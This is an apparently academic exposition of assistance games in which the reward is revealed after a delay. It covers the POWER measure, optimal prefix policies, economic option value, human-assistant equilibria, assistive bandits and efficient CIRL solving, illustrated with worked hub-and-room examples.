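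The driver example does not fully fit these premises, because the revelation time depends on the driver's actions: where the driver waits affects how soon a request comes and who makes it. A driver who understood this would head for busy streets partly to get a request sooner, a motive that the model leaves out. The restaurant fits better in this respect, since chopping vegetables does not bring in customers, but more customers will come after the first. In the game, θ never changes, so the assistant has nothing further to prepare for once it has learned θ. A cook who applied Lemma 2.3 to the first order as though it were the only one would use up the last of the onions if that made the dish slightly better, leaving none for the next table.

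## What the assistant should do before the reward is revealed

To choose between staying in the hub and going to room A, the assistant needs a measure of how good a position is while the goal is still unknown. Turner and colleagues take this measure from earlier work on whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power almost regardless of their goals.

### How good a position is

In that earlier work, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the average optimal value of a state s as

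V*_D(s) = E[V*_R(s)]

with the reward function R drawn from the prior D. For each possible reward function, one works out how well the assistant could do from s if it knew that function, and then averages the results. The order matters. Averaging the reward functions first and then looking for the best policy gives a number that is usually lower. From the hub it gives 5.4, the value of going to A and staying there, because a single policy has to serve both goals.

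In the two-goal example, averaging the optimal values from the previous section gives 9 in the hub, 0.6 × 10 = 6 in room A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 in room B.

As a measure of what an agent is able to do, the average optimal value has two defects. It includes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. With a discount rate of 0.99 the three values would be 99, 60 and 40, although the rooms and the moves between them are the same. Turner, Smith and colleagues correct both defects in a quantity they call POWER, in capitals:

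POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the current reward. A reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 in the example. The factor in front divides by this amount to turn the total into a reward per step. POWER is therefore the reward per step that the assistant could expect from the next step onwards if it learned the reward function now.

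| State | Average reward | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 9 | (9 − 0)/9 = 1 |
| Room A | 0.6 | 6 | (6 − 0.6)/9 = 0.6 |
| Room B | 0.4 | 4 | (4 − 0.4)/9 = 0.4 |

The hub has as much POWER as any state could have under this prior. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that POWER is at most the average, over the prior, of the highest reward in any state. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can always move from it to any state in one step and then stay there, as it can from the hub.

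They also prove that POWER barely changes across moves that the agent can easily undo. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, a limit of 0.1 here. The POWER of the hub and room A differs by 0.4, which is possible only because the move is one-way. If the assistant could walk back from either room to the hub, POWER would rise to 0.96 in A and 0.94 in B. The average optimal value of A would rise to 9.24, more than the hub's 9, because it includes the reward that the assistant may already be collecting in A.

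POWER depends on the prior as well as on the layout of the world. Adding a third room that certainly gives no reward would not raise the hub's POWER. A dead end has the highest possible POWER if the prior assigns probability 1 to the dead end being the only place that gives reward. An option therefore adds to POWER only to the extent that the human might turn out to want it, even though POWER measures the assistant's ability, not the human's.

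### Splitting the return in two

Theorem 2.7, the central result of Turner and colleagues, follows in three steps from the previous section's formula for the expected reward of a prefix policy.

1. Until the revelation, neither the assistant's path nor the revelation time depends on R. The average over R can therefore be taken separately at each step, which replaces R with the average reward function R̄, and V*_R with the average optimal value:
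   E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(τ−1)R̄(s_(τ−1)) + γ^τ V*_D(s_τ)]
2. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives V*_D(s) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s). Substituting this for the last term moves the reward at the revelation step into the sum with the earlier rewards.
3. Multiplying everything by 1 − γ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and keeps the numbers finite as γ approaches 1.

The result is

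(1 − γ) · ER = (1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^τ R̄(s_τ)] + E[γ^(τ+1) · POWER(s_τ)]

The first term is the average reward that the assistant collects up to and including the step at which the human speaks. It includes that step because the assistant gets the reward of its current state whatever the human says. The second term is the assistant's ability to pursue whatever the human announces, discounted for the time spent waiting.

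Suppose the assistant knows that the human will speak at step 3. If it stays in the hub, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656. If it goes to A, the first term is 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.146 and the second is 0.9⁴ × 0.6 = 0.394, for a total of 0.540. Multiplying by 10 to undo the rescaling gives 6.56 for staying and 5.40 for going to A, so the assistant should stay. If the human speaks at step 5 instead, staying is worth only 5.31. Going to A is still worth 5.40, because an assistant shut in a room cannot use the message. The assistant should therefore wait for an announcement four steps away, but not for one five steps away.

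In some cases one of the two terms drops out. Turner and colleagues list these in their Proposition 2.8.

If the average reward is the same in every state, the first term is the same for every policy, and only POWER at the revelation matters. This happens when the prior treats all states alike, for example by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution, or by picking one state at random to carry all the reward. The second prior is close to what Krakovna and colleagues assumed in their earlier work. If the hub, A and B were each equally likely to be the only state with any reward, the average reward would be 1/3 everywhere, while POWER would be 1 in the hub and 1/3 in the rooms. The assistant should then stay in the hub however long the human takes to reveal the reward.

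Even in this case, the assistant should not always head for the state with the most POWER, because the message may arrive while it is on the way. Suppose an Uber driver is waiting in a suburb, ten minutes from the city centre on a motorway without exits. There are many more passengers in the centre. The driver should go if they expect a booking within the hour, but stay if they expect one within a minute.

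If γ = 1, the first term vanishes and the return again depends only on POWER at the revelation. The return is then the long-run reward per step, which no finite wait affects.

If POWER is the same in every state, only the first term matters. An example is a lamp that the assistant can switch from any colour to any other in one step. Nothing the assistant does now restricts what it can do later, so it should choose the colour with the highest average reward. The published proposition has a small error, as it adds up the rewards only to step τ − 1, while the proof correctly includes step τ. If the human is certain to speak at step 1, the printed version counts only the reward of the initial state, which would make every first choice of colour equally good. But the lamp already has its new colour by then, so the reward for that colour should count too.

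If both average reward and POWER are equal everywhere, every prefix policy is optimal. The same is true if γ = 0, because then only the reward of the initial state counts.

At the other extreme, the human never speaks. The second term is zero, and the assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward function, as a reward learner does when no more information is coming. Turner and colleagues add that the same holds in the limit as the expected revelation time goes to infinity. This needs a qualification, because the average wait can be long even when there is a good chance of an early message. Suppose the human speaks at step 1 with probability 0.9 and at step 91 with probability 0.1. The average wait is 10 steps, but staying in the hub is worth at least 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, well above the 5.40 for going to A. If the human were certain to speak at step 10, the average wait would be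 the same, but staying would be worth only 3.14. Moving the late date from step 91 to step one million would greatly raise the average wait but hardly change the value of staying.

The average of γ^τ, the discount at the revelation, has to approach zero. For a given average wait, this discount is lowest on average when the date is certain, because an early revelation raises it more than an equally late one lowers it. Uncertainty about the date therefore favours waiting, so the assistant needs to know more than the average wait to choose whether to wait.

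### A revelation that may come at any step

Turner and colleagues fill this gap with the geometric distribution and its constant probability p, because it has the highest entropy for a given average wait. Entropy, −Σ P(τ = t) log P(τ = t), measures how uncertain a distribution leaves the date. To maximise it while keeping the average wait fixed and the probabilities adding up to 1, one can use Lagrange multipliers, which give the condition

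log P(τ = t) = a + bt

for some constants a and b. Each probability is thus a fixed fraction of the one before it. The only distribution over steps 1, 2, 3, … with this property is the geometric one.

This is a sensible rule for someone who knows nothing else about the date, but the choice of distribution can change what the assistant should do. If the revelation time is geometric with an average wait of five steps, staying in the hub is worth 5.79, so the assistant should stay. If the human is certain to speak at step 5, the assistant should go to A. A designer who knows that the human reviews the assistant's work every Friday should use that schedule, not just the average wait.

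The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so during the silence nothing changes for the assistant except the state of the world. Some optimal prefix policy is therefore stationary, meaning that the assistant can choose its action from the current state alone. No other distribution over whole steps is memoryless. If the human speaks at either step 1 or step 91, for example, the assistant should stay in the hub for one step and then go to A if it has heard nothing, because it then knows that the message is ninety steps away. With a geometric revelation time, if waiting in the hub is right at the start, it is still right after a thousand steps of silence.

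Finding the stationary policy takes a little algebra. The probability that the human is still silent at step i is (1 − p)^i, and in that case the assistant collects the average reward R̄(s_i). The probability that the human speaks exactly at step i is (1 − p)^(i−1) · p, and from then on the assistant's prospects are worth V*_D(s_i). Adding up over the steps gives

ER = R̄(s₀) + Σ γ^i (1 − p)^(i−1) [(1 − p) · R̄(s_i) + p · V*_D(s_i)]

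where the sum starts at i = 1 and the states are averaged over whatever chance does under π. The expression in square brackets depends only on the state, so it can serve as a reward function:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V*_D(s)

The weight γ^i (1 − p)^(i−1) equals ((1 − p)γ)^i times the constant 1/(1 − p), so (1 − p)γ can serve as the discount rate. Neither the constant nor the reward of the initial state affects which policy is best. This gives Theorem 2.9: if p and γ are strictly between 0 and 1, any policy optimal for the reward function R′ at the discount rate (1 − p)γ is an optimal prefix policy.

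R′ balances earning reward now against preparing for the revelation. If the human rarely speaks, p is close to 0 and R′ is close to the average reward. If the human is likely to speak at the next step, R′ is close to the average optimal value, and the assistant should be in a useful state when that happens. The discount rate is lower than γ because the waiting period can end at any step, so rewards that depend on a long wait count for less. This doesn't make the assistant short-sighted about the human's interests, because V*_D already includes all the reward it can earn after the revelation, discounted at γ.

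The theorem gives the right ranking of policies, but the total of R′ is not the expected reward in the game. With p = 1/6, for example, staying in the hub earns a discounted total of 6 under R′, whereas its expected reward is 5.4. An equivalent way to write the problem avoids the conversion. Let W(s) be the best expected reward from state s if the human has not spoken yet. Then

W(s) = R̄(s) + γ · max over a of E[p · V*_D(s′) + (1 − p) · W(s′)]

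where s′ is the state that follows action a. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving MDPs, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can come next.

This reduction replaces a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard to solve in general, with an ordinary MDP. Suppose the prior contains n reward functions. The designer solves the MDP once for each of them, averages the n optimal value functions to get V*_D, and then solves one more MDP with the reward function R′. The two-goal example therefore requires solving three small MDPs. Most of the saving comes from the premises of the game and doesn't depend on the geometric distribution. POMDPs are hard because the agent has to plan for how its belief will change, and here the belief changes only once, from the prior to certainty. If the reveal time had a different distribution and a latest possible date, the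 designer could add a clock to the state and solve a larger MDP. Most of the computation goes into V*_D, which requires a separate solution for every reward function in the prior.

### When to wait in the two-goal example

Only two plans are worth comparing, since B has a lower average reward than A and a lower average optimal value. Going to A is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for any p. Staying in the hub until the revelation is worth 9 at the time the human speaks, so its present value is 9 times the average of γ^τ. For a geometric revelation time that average is

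pγ + (1 − p)pγ² + (1 − p)²pγ³ + … = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

Let q be the prior probability of the likelier goal, here 0.6. Both plans contain the same factor of 9, so it cancels, and the assistant should wait if and only if

pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ) > q

| Probability p of speaking at each step | Average wait in steps | Value of staying in the hub | Value of going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.79 | 5.40 |
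| 0.1 | 10 | 4.26 | 5.40 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.79 | 5.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.36 | 5.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.10 | 5.40 |

The switch comes at p = 1/6, where R′ is 1.5 in both the hub and room A. Written in terms of the average wait, the condition is easier to read. The assistant should stay if

average wait < (γ/(1 − γ)) · ((1 − q)/q)

The first factor measures patience and is 9 here. The second is the odds against the more likely goal, 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. Their product is 6 steps.

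A more patient assistant should be willing to wait much longer. With a discount rate of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it should accept an average wait of up to 66 steps. Greater confidence in the likelier goal shortens the acceptable wait. At a discount rate of 0.9, the limit is 9 steps if the two goals are equally likely and 2.25 steps if one of them has a probability of 0.8. Once that probability exceeds 0.9, the limit falls below one step, so the assistant should go straight to A even if it knows that the human will speak at step 1, because a one-step delay loses more expected reward than the risk of being wrong.

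The assistant can act usefully while it waits. If it started one step outside the hub, with no other way in, it should walk to the hub at once, since it loses nothing by doing so and makes the eventual message more useful. The same reasoning explains the pie crust and the chopped vegetables. It also applies when standing still is risky. If the door to room B were about to jam, the average optimal value of the hub would fall when the door jammed, and an assistant following R′ would take this into account.

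### The economics of flexibility

Economists had met both halves of this problem by the end of the 1970s. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose between menus, knowing that they will pick one item from the menu later. Someone who is sure of their tastes should value a menu as highly as its best item, and adding other items should make no difference. But people often want to keep a choice open. They may rank a menu with both fish and steak above a menu with only fish and also above one with only steak. Kreps shows that such preferences can make sense if the person behaves as though uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu X is then the best choice from it under each possible taste θ, averaged over tastes:

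U(X) = E[max over x in X of u(x, θ)]

The average optimal value has this form. The tastes are the reward functions, and the menu is the set of futures that the assistant can still bring about. Suppose the assistant is in the hub when the human reveals the reward function. The menu is worth 5.4 if only door A is open, 3.6 if only door B is open, and 9 if both are open. An assistant that knew the reward function beforehand would need only one of the doors.

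The comparison with menus also shows why the definition of POWER omits the current step. Turner, Smith and colleagues describe each possible future by the discounted number of steps that the agent spends in each state. From the next step onwards, an assistant in room A can only spend all 9 discounted steps in A, while an assistant in the hub can spend them in A, in B or in the hub. The hub's menu contains the menu of each room, so the hub has at least as much POWER as either room under every prior. The average optimal value, which includes the current step, can be lower in the hub. If the prior gives probability 1 to A being the rewarded room, the average optimal value is 10 in room A and 9 in the hub.

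In Kreps's formula, only the product of a taste's probability and strength affects the average, so a person's choices between menus can't distinguish a likely but weak taste from an unlikely but strong one. The same holds in the game. If the goals in the two-goal example were equally likely, but A gave a reward of 1.2 and B gave 0.8, the average rewards, the average optimal values and the best prefix policy would all stay the same. A designer who writes down a prior therefore also has to decide how much a unit of reward under one reward function counts relative to a unit under another.

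Kreps starts from a person's preferences and derives their uncertainty about tastes, whereas Turner and colleagues start from a given prior and derive what to do. Kreps's menus also earn nothing while the person waits, and the timing of the later choice makes no difference. His formula therefore corresponds to the average optimal value, but nothing in it corresponds to the average reward before the revelation or to p. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to many periods, for problems such as how much to consume now and how much to save. Its formulas are Bellman equations, like the one for W above. The person in that model is uncertain about their future taste for immediate consumption, which can change from one period to the next. In the delayed game, the human's reward function never changes, and the assistant learns it only once.

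In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examine the loss from acting too early. They show that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents their analysis as a decision tree. A landowner can develop land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and decide again in the second period. The benefits of development are known, but those of preservation may turn out to be high or low.

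Suppose development is worth 2 in the first period and 5 in the second, and preservation is worth nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with equal probability. If the owner will learn nothing before the second period, preserving the land is worth 5 and developing it is worth 7, so the owner should develop. But if the owner will learn the value of preservation by then, preserving first is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, because the owner can still develop the land if preservation turns out to be worth nothing. The increase from 5 to 7.5 is the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't require the owner to dislike risk, and in this example the owner, like the assistant, only compares averages.

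*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines the quasi-option value as the value of postponing with the prospect of learning, minus the value of postponing without it. To apply this to the hub, suppose the assistant waits one step and then goes to A if the human is still silent. Postponing without the prospect of news would be worth 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86. News comes with probability p and raises the assistant's expected value at that point from 5.4 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 0.9 × 3.6p = 3.24p. Under Traeger's rule for when to act, the assistant should go to A now only if 5.4 exceeds 4.86 + 3.24p, which holds when p is below 1/6. The rule gives the same answer as Theorem 2.9 because the geometric distribution has no memory, so if waiting one more step is worthwhile now, it will be worthwhile again at the next step.

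The terminology in this literature is less settled than the mathematics. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost–benefit analysis, prefers to define quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment. If the human is certain to speak at step 1, this gives 8.1 − 5.4 = 2.7, whereas Traeger's definition gives 3.24. The difference of 0.54 is the value lost by going to A one step later. In this example, the OECD's figure equals what Traeger calls the Dixit–Pindyck option value, after two economists who developed the idea for business investment.

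The OECD names uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting as the three ingredients of quasi-option value. In the two-goal example, waiting at the hub makes sense only when all three are present. An assistant that is certain of the goal should go to the right room, and one that will never hear from the human should go to A. If doors led back from the rooms to the hub, the assistant should go to A at once, whatever p is. It could walk back if the human named B, and A would have both a higher average reward than the hub and a higher average optimal value (9.24 against 9).

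The OECD also warns that delay can itself cause irreversible harm. Postponing action on climate change avoids spending that a country could never recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. Arrow and Fisher's model leaves this problem out because its land does not deteriorate while the owner waits. The formula of Turner and colleagues includes it because it evaluates the state the assistant will be in when the human reveals the reward.

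Better information makes caution more worthwhile under some conditions, but not all. Mäler shows that it does so for irreversible choices that are all or nothing, like the choice between the rooms. It also does so for choices of degree if the total benefit is the sum of the two periods' benefits and each shows diminishing returns. The effect can fail under other conditions, although Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, find that it is more widespread than economists had generally recognised. For the delayed game, the corresponding claim would be that a higher p always leads the assistant towards states with more POWER. The driver in the suburb is a counterexample, since the prospect of an early booking is a reason not to set out for the centre.

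There is little evidence on how much flexibility is worth in practice. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified more conservation, but that this mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of their value right. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about the water quality of a lake in Iowa and estimated that the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of what people would pay for the options to improve it. The value of flexibility also varies widely in the two-goal example, where the prospect of a message adds nothing to the value of the best plan if p is below 1/6, but adds 50% if the human is certain to speak at step 1.

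In all these economic models, nobody has the information yet, so the landowner cannot ask anyone what preservation will be worth. In the delayed game, however, the human knows from the start which room gives the reward. With p = 0.5, the assistant's best plan is worth about 7.4, but it would be worth 9 if the human spoke at step 0. The human's silence therefore lowers the value by about 1.6 for both the human and the assistant.

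## Why the human would wait, and which strategies are in equilibrium

The human could avoid the loss from silence by speaking at step 0. Turner and colleagues fix the human's policy in advance, so they don't have to explain why the human stays silent. To find out whether that policy makes sense for the human, we have to let the human choose its own policy.

### Best responses and equilibria

Let ER(πᴴ, πᴬ) be the expected reward when the human follows πᴴ and the assistant follows πᴬ. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone:

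ER(πᴴ, πᴬ) ≥ ER(π, πᴬ) for every human policy π

ER(πᴴ, πᴬ) ≥ ER(πᴴ, π) for every assistant policy π

A solution of the delayed specification game has to satisfy only the second condition.

Because both players in an assistance game receive the same reward, the game has a best joint policy, which is the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. The best joint policy is always an equilibrium. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that a player who deviates from it only produces another pair, and no pair has a higher expected reward. An equilibrium can still be worse than the best joint policy. For example, two friends who each go to the worse of two cafés because they expect to meet there are in equilibrium, since neither wants to sit alone in the better one.

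A robot's strategy can be a best response to a sensible-looking human without being part of any equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot assumes that the human acts as though alone. In their office-supplies game, suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, and the human's own two items also count towards the reward. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. So a human who knows how the robot learns should stop acting as though alone, which makes the robot's assumption wrong.

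### Three explanations for the delay

A human who knows the reward function and can communicate it freely should do so at once. An assistant that knows R from the start can earn V*_R(s₀), the most that any pair of policies can earn under R. Silence does no harm if the assistant would do the same thing anyway, like the robot making the crust, but it never helps. The human policy in the delayed game is therefore not a best response under these conditions. Players also seem to communicate in practice. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

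One explanation for the delay is that the human is out of reach. Alice is at the office and can't send a message before the revelation time, but she speaks as soon as she can. However, she could have named the filling before she left, so the explanation also needs a reason why the question didn't come up then. The explanation fits the Uber driver better, since the driver can't ask a passenger whom the app has not yet assigned.

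The effort of working out what one wants and putting it into words can also explain a delay, but only if that effort is going to fall. Suppose speaking carries a fixed penalty c. If the assistant is waiting in the hub, speaking now is worth 9 − c and speaking at the next step is worth 0.9 × (9 − c), so the human should speak now if c is below 9 and never if it is above 9. If instead the penalty is 5 now because the human is in a meeting and 1 at the next step, speaking is worth 4 now and 7.2 later, so the human should wait. Being out of reach is the extreme case, in which the penalty is prohibitive until the revelation time.

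The remaining possibility is that the human does not yet know the reward function. A customer who has not seen the menu cannot order, and designers who have not noticed a mistake in their reward function cannot correct it. In the usual assistance game, the human observes θ at the start. Suppose instead that both players begin with the same prior, that the human learns the reward function at the revelation time τ, and that neither player can affect τ. The human stays silent until τ and then states the reward function. The assistant follows an optimal prefix policy until then, and afterwards an optimal policy for the stated reward function. These two policies are in equilibrium, and the proof has three steps.

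1. Before τ, neither player knows anything about θ beyond the prior. Whatever policies they follow, the path to s_τ cannot depend on θ, so each state on the way earns the average reward R̄ in expectation.
2. From τ onwards, no pair of policies can earn more than V*_R(s_τ), which is V*_D(s_τ) when averaged over the prior.
3. No pair can therefore earn more than the solution of the delayed game, which makes the sum of these two parts as large as possible.

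The pair is therefore the best joint policy, which makes it an equilibrium. The same proof applies to Alice at the office, because what she knows cannot reach the robot before τ. All the results about prefix policies still hold, but the loss from silence, about 1.6 in the two-goal example with p = 0.5, now results from the players' shared ignorance, and 7.36 is the most the two can get.

The proof assumes that the human has no private information about the date of the revelation. A human who doesn't know what they want may still know when they will find out, and should then tell the assistant. With p = 0.1, an assistant that knows only the distribution of τ should go to A, for a value of 5.40. If the human could announce the date at the start, the assistant would wait in the hub when the revelation was at most four steps away and otherwise go to A. This would raise the value to 5.97. The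 delayed game doesn't allow such an announcement, because the human can only state reward functions.

### When a message has a price

When sending a message has a cost, the assistant can infer something different from silence. In the two-goal example, suppose the human can send a message only once, at cost c, before the assistant's first move. The message always truthfully names the room with the reward, and the assistant acts on it. If the assistant receives no message, it picks a room, since staying in the hub would yield no reward.

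| The human speaks | After silence the assistant goes to | Value | Value if c = 1 | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | A or B (silence never occurs) | 9 − c | 8.0 | Only if c = 0 |
| Only if the goal is B | A | 9 − 0.4c | 8.6 | If c ≤ 9 |
| Only if the goal is A | B | 9 − 0.6c | 8.4 | If c ≤ 9 |
| Never | A | 5.4 | 5.4 | If c ≥ 9 |

We can check the last column by fixing what the assistant does after silence and working out the human's best response. If the assistant goes to A after silence, speaking gives the human 9 − c whichever goal is the true one, while silence gives 9 if the goal is A and 0 if it is B. So when c is below 9, the human should speak only if the goal is B. The assistant is then right to go to A after silence, because the human is silent only when the goal is A. When c is above 9, the human should never speak, and the assistant should go to A because it is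 the more likely goal.

Speaking only if the goal is B is also the best joint policy for any cost of speaking between 0 and 9. Silence is the only signal that has no cost, so the players should use it for the more likely goal. Hotel guests follow a similar rule when they contact the hotel only if something is wrong with their room.

Using silence for the less likely goal, B, is still an equilibrium. With c = 1 its value is 8.4, which is 0.2 less than using silence for the more likely goal, but neither player can raise it by changing strategy alone. If the human spoke only for B while the assistant still took silence to mean B, the value would fall to 3.2. If only the assistant changed its reading of silence, the value would fall to 4.8.

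When speaking has a positive cost c, always speaking is an equilibrium only if the assistant has an odd plan for silence, such as tossing a coin to choose a room. Silence is then worth 4.5 whatever the goal, so the human should always speak if c is at most 4.5. The assistant loses nothing by this plan because the human never stays silent. But the plan makes sense only if the assistant would consider both goals equally likely after silence. If the human occasionally failed to speak by accident, equally often under either goal, the assistant should consider A 60% likely and go there. The human could then avoid the cost of speaking by staying silent when the goal is A.

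There is also an equilibrium in which nobody communicates, even if sending messages carries no penalty. The human has no reason to send a message if the assistant will go to A whatever it hears, and the assistant has no reason to listen if the human never sends one. This equilibrium has a value of 5.4. Turner and colleagues exclude it by fixing the meaning of messages in advance.

In the best equilibrium, silence raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 1. This contradicts the premise that the assistant gets no clues before the revelation, and an assistant that relies on that premise can do badly. Suppose the human may speak at any step and follows the rule of speaking only if the goal is B, but the assistant believes it is playing the delayed game with p = 0.5. The assistant stays in the hub, and if the goal is A, it waits forever for a message that the human thinks is unnecessary. With c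 = 1, the value is 3.2, compared with 8.6 if the assistant understood the rule.

Waiting also serves as a signal in a larger game. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), a human and a robot cook together, each preparing one ingredient or nothing at each step. The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. In the best joint policy, the robot starts with meat while the human prepares tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a move, but preparing meat or bread would not show which dish the human wants, because both dishes use them. When the human waits, the robot can infer that they want a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. Unlike in the delayed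 game, whether the human waits depends entirely on θ.

### A human who learns by trying

The equilibrium under shared ignorance rests on the assumption that the human finds out what they want independently of the assistant. But people often find out by trying things, and then what they learn depends on what the assistant does. If the human in the two-goal example could tell which room has the reward only by seeing the assistant collect it, the human would never send a message while the assistant waited in the hub, so the assistant should go to A at once.

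Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a simple model of such a human in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a choice among N "arms", each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the robot pulls that arm or another one. The human sees the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions. Together they aim for low regret, which is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

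When a human already knows the arms' average rewards and suggests the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm they have suggested most. The expected total regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. An ordinary bandit player has to learn the averages, so their expected regret must grow at least logarithmically with time.

Chan and colleagues show that when the human is still learning, the average regret per round can fall to zero under a weak condition, which is that the human suggests the arm with the best results so far more often than any other arm. The robot pulls every arm occasionally, at ever longer intervals but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm suggested most often. The scheduled pulls give the human enough experience of every arm to judge it correctly. No assistant can help in this way in the delayed game, where the human's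 knowledge does not depend on what happens.

The team can fail permanently if the robot assumes the human already knows how good each arm is when the human is still learning. Suppose one arm has a known average and the other is better but unfamiliar. The human tries the unfamiliar arm, has bad luck and suggests the familiar one from then on. A robot that pulls the most suggested arm will soon pull only the familiar one, so the human never gets the evidence that the other arm is better.

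Chan and colleagues also found that a human who learns better can make the team perform worse. "Win-stay-lose-shift" is a crude strategy for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. It repeats the last arm after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. Someone who uses it alone never stops returning to bad arms. But when the human suggests arms and a robot chooses which to pull, the robot can infer every reward from the suggestions and play as well as the best possible bandit player. A more skilful human who considers the whole history before each suggestion may reveal less about the last reward.

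For the robot to pick a wrong arm with probability at most f, the human's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With 16 arms and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 2.6 bits.

In the experiments, simulated humans faced four arms for 50 rounds, and the robots were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across strategies, the team's regret tended to be lower when the human's first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82). How much the robot helped also depended heavily on its model of the human. A human who usually chose the arm with the best record, and sometimes a random one, gained 2.13 in reward from a robot trained for that strategy, but lost 3.95 with a robot trained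 for a human who already knew the best arm.

The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the robot being able to override the human's suggestions. In variants where the human pulls some arms directly, the strategy does less well because a choice made only to inform the robot uses up a real pull. In one variant, the robot decides each round whether to act or let the human act. The trained robot first tried the arms so that the human could learn, then watched the human choose, and finally pulled the arm it thought best. An assistant that shapes what the human learns has some influence over what the human will ask for.

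Seven years later, Lawrence Chan, the first author, still thought the work's core idea was sound. People often discover their preferences only through experience, and an assistant that ignores this can prevent them from learning. But Chan thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, found the supposedly surprising result about crude learners fairly obvious, and wished the work had included data from real people. By Chan's account, hardly anyone in AI safety has built on it. The work still shows why the equilibrium under shared ignorance is a special case, since that result holds only if the human can learn without the assistant's help.

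### Computing an equilibrium

Finding the best joint policy is much harder than finding the best response to a fixed human. At each step, the coordinator in the reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues must choose an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ. In a two-ingredient version of the cooking game, the human has three options at each step, including doing nothing. With six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and each additional recipe triples the number.

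Malik and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2018. Their method works backwards from the end of the game. Each robot plan it evaluates already specifies how the robot will respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the method can calculate the best human action for each θ directly and discard all other rules for choosing the human's action. They proved that this never discards the best joint policy. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory and theirs took 0.16 seconds.

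The method also works for imperfect humans, provided that the probability of each action depends on its value given the robot's plan. When Malik and colleagues simulated humans who chose their actions to inform the robot, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human made random errors. When the simulated humans acted as though alone, the figure was about 70% without errors and 40% with them. A small pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, suggested that real people adapt their actions to inform a robot.

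Exact solutions still require planning over everything the robot might come to believe. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) identifies a class of games that need no such planning because a single human action settles the goal. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one. The target is either the side shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or the mixed shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

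Suppose the robot gives the side shape a probability of 0.2, but the human wants that shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human acts as though alone expects this move with probability 1 if the human wants the side shape and 1/2 if the human wants the mixed shape. Its belief in the side shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human starts on top, the side shape is already impossible. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the side shape is below 1/3, the human cannot get that shape.

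Reasoning one round further solves this. A human who wants the mixed shape and anticipates this robot's behavior should start on top, because the robot will then certainly place its block at the side. A robot that expects this can take a human's block at the side as proof that they want the side shape. A human who wants the mixed shape loses no reward by following this code and starting on top.

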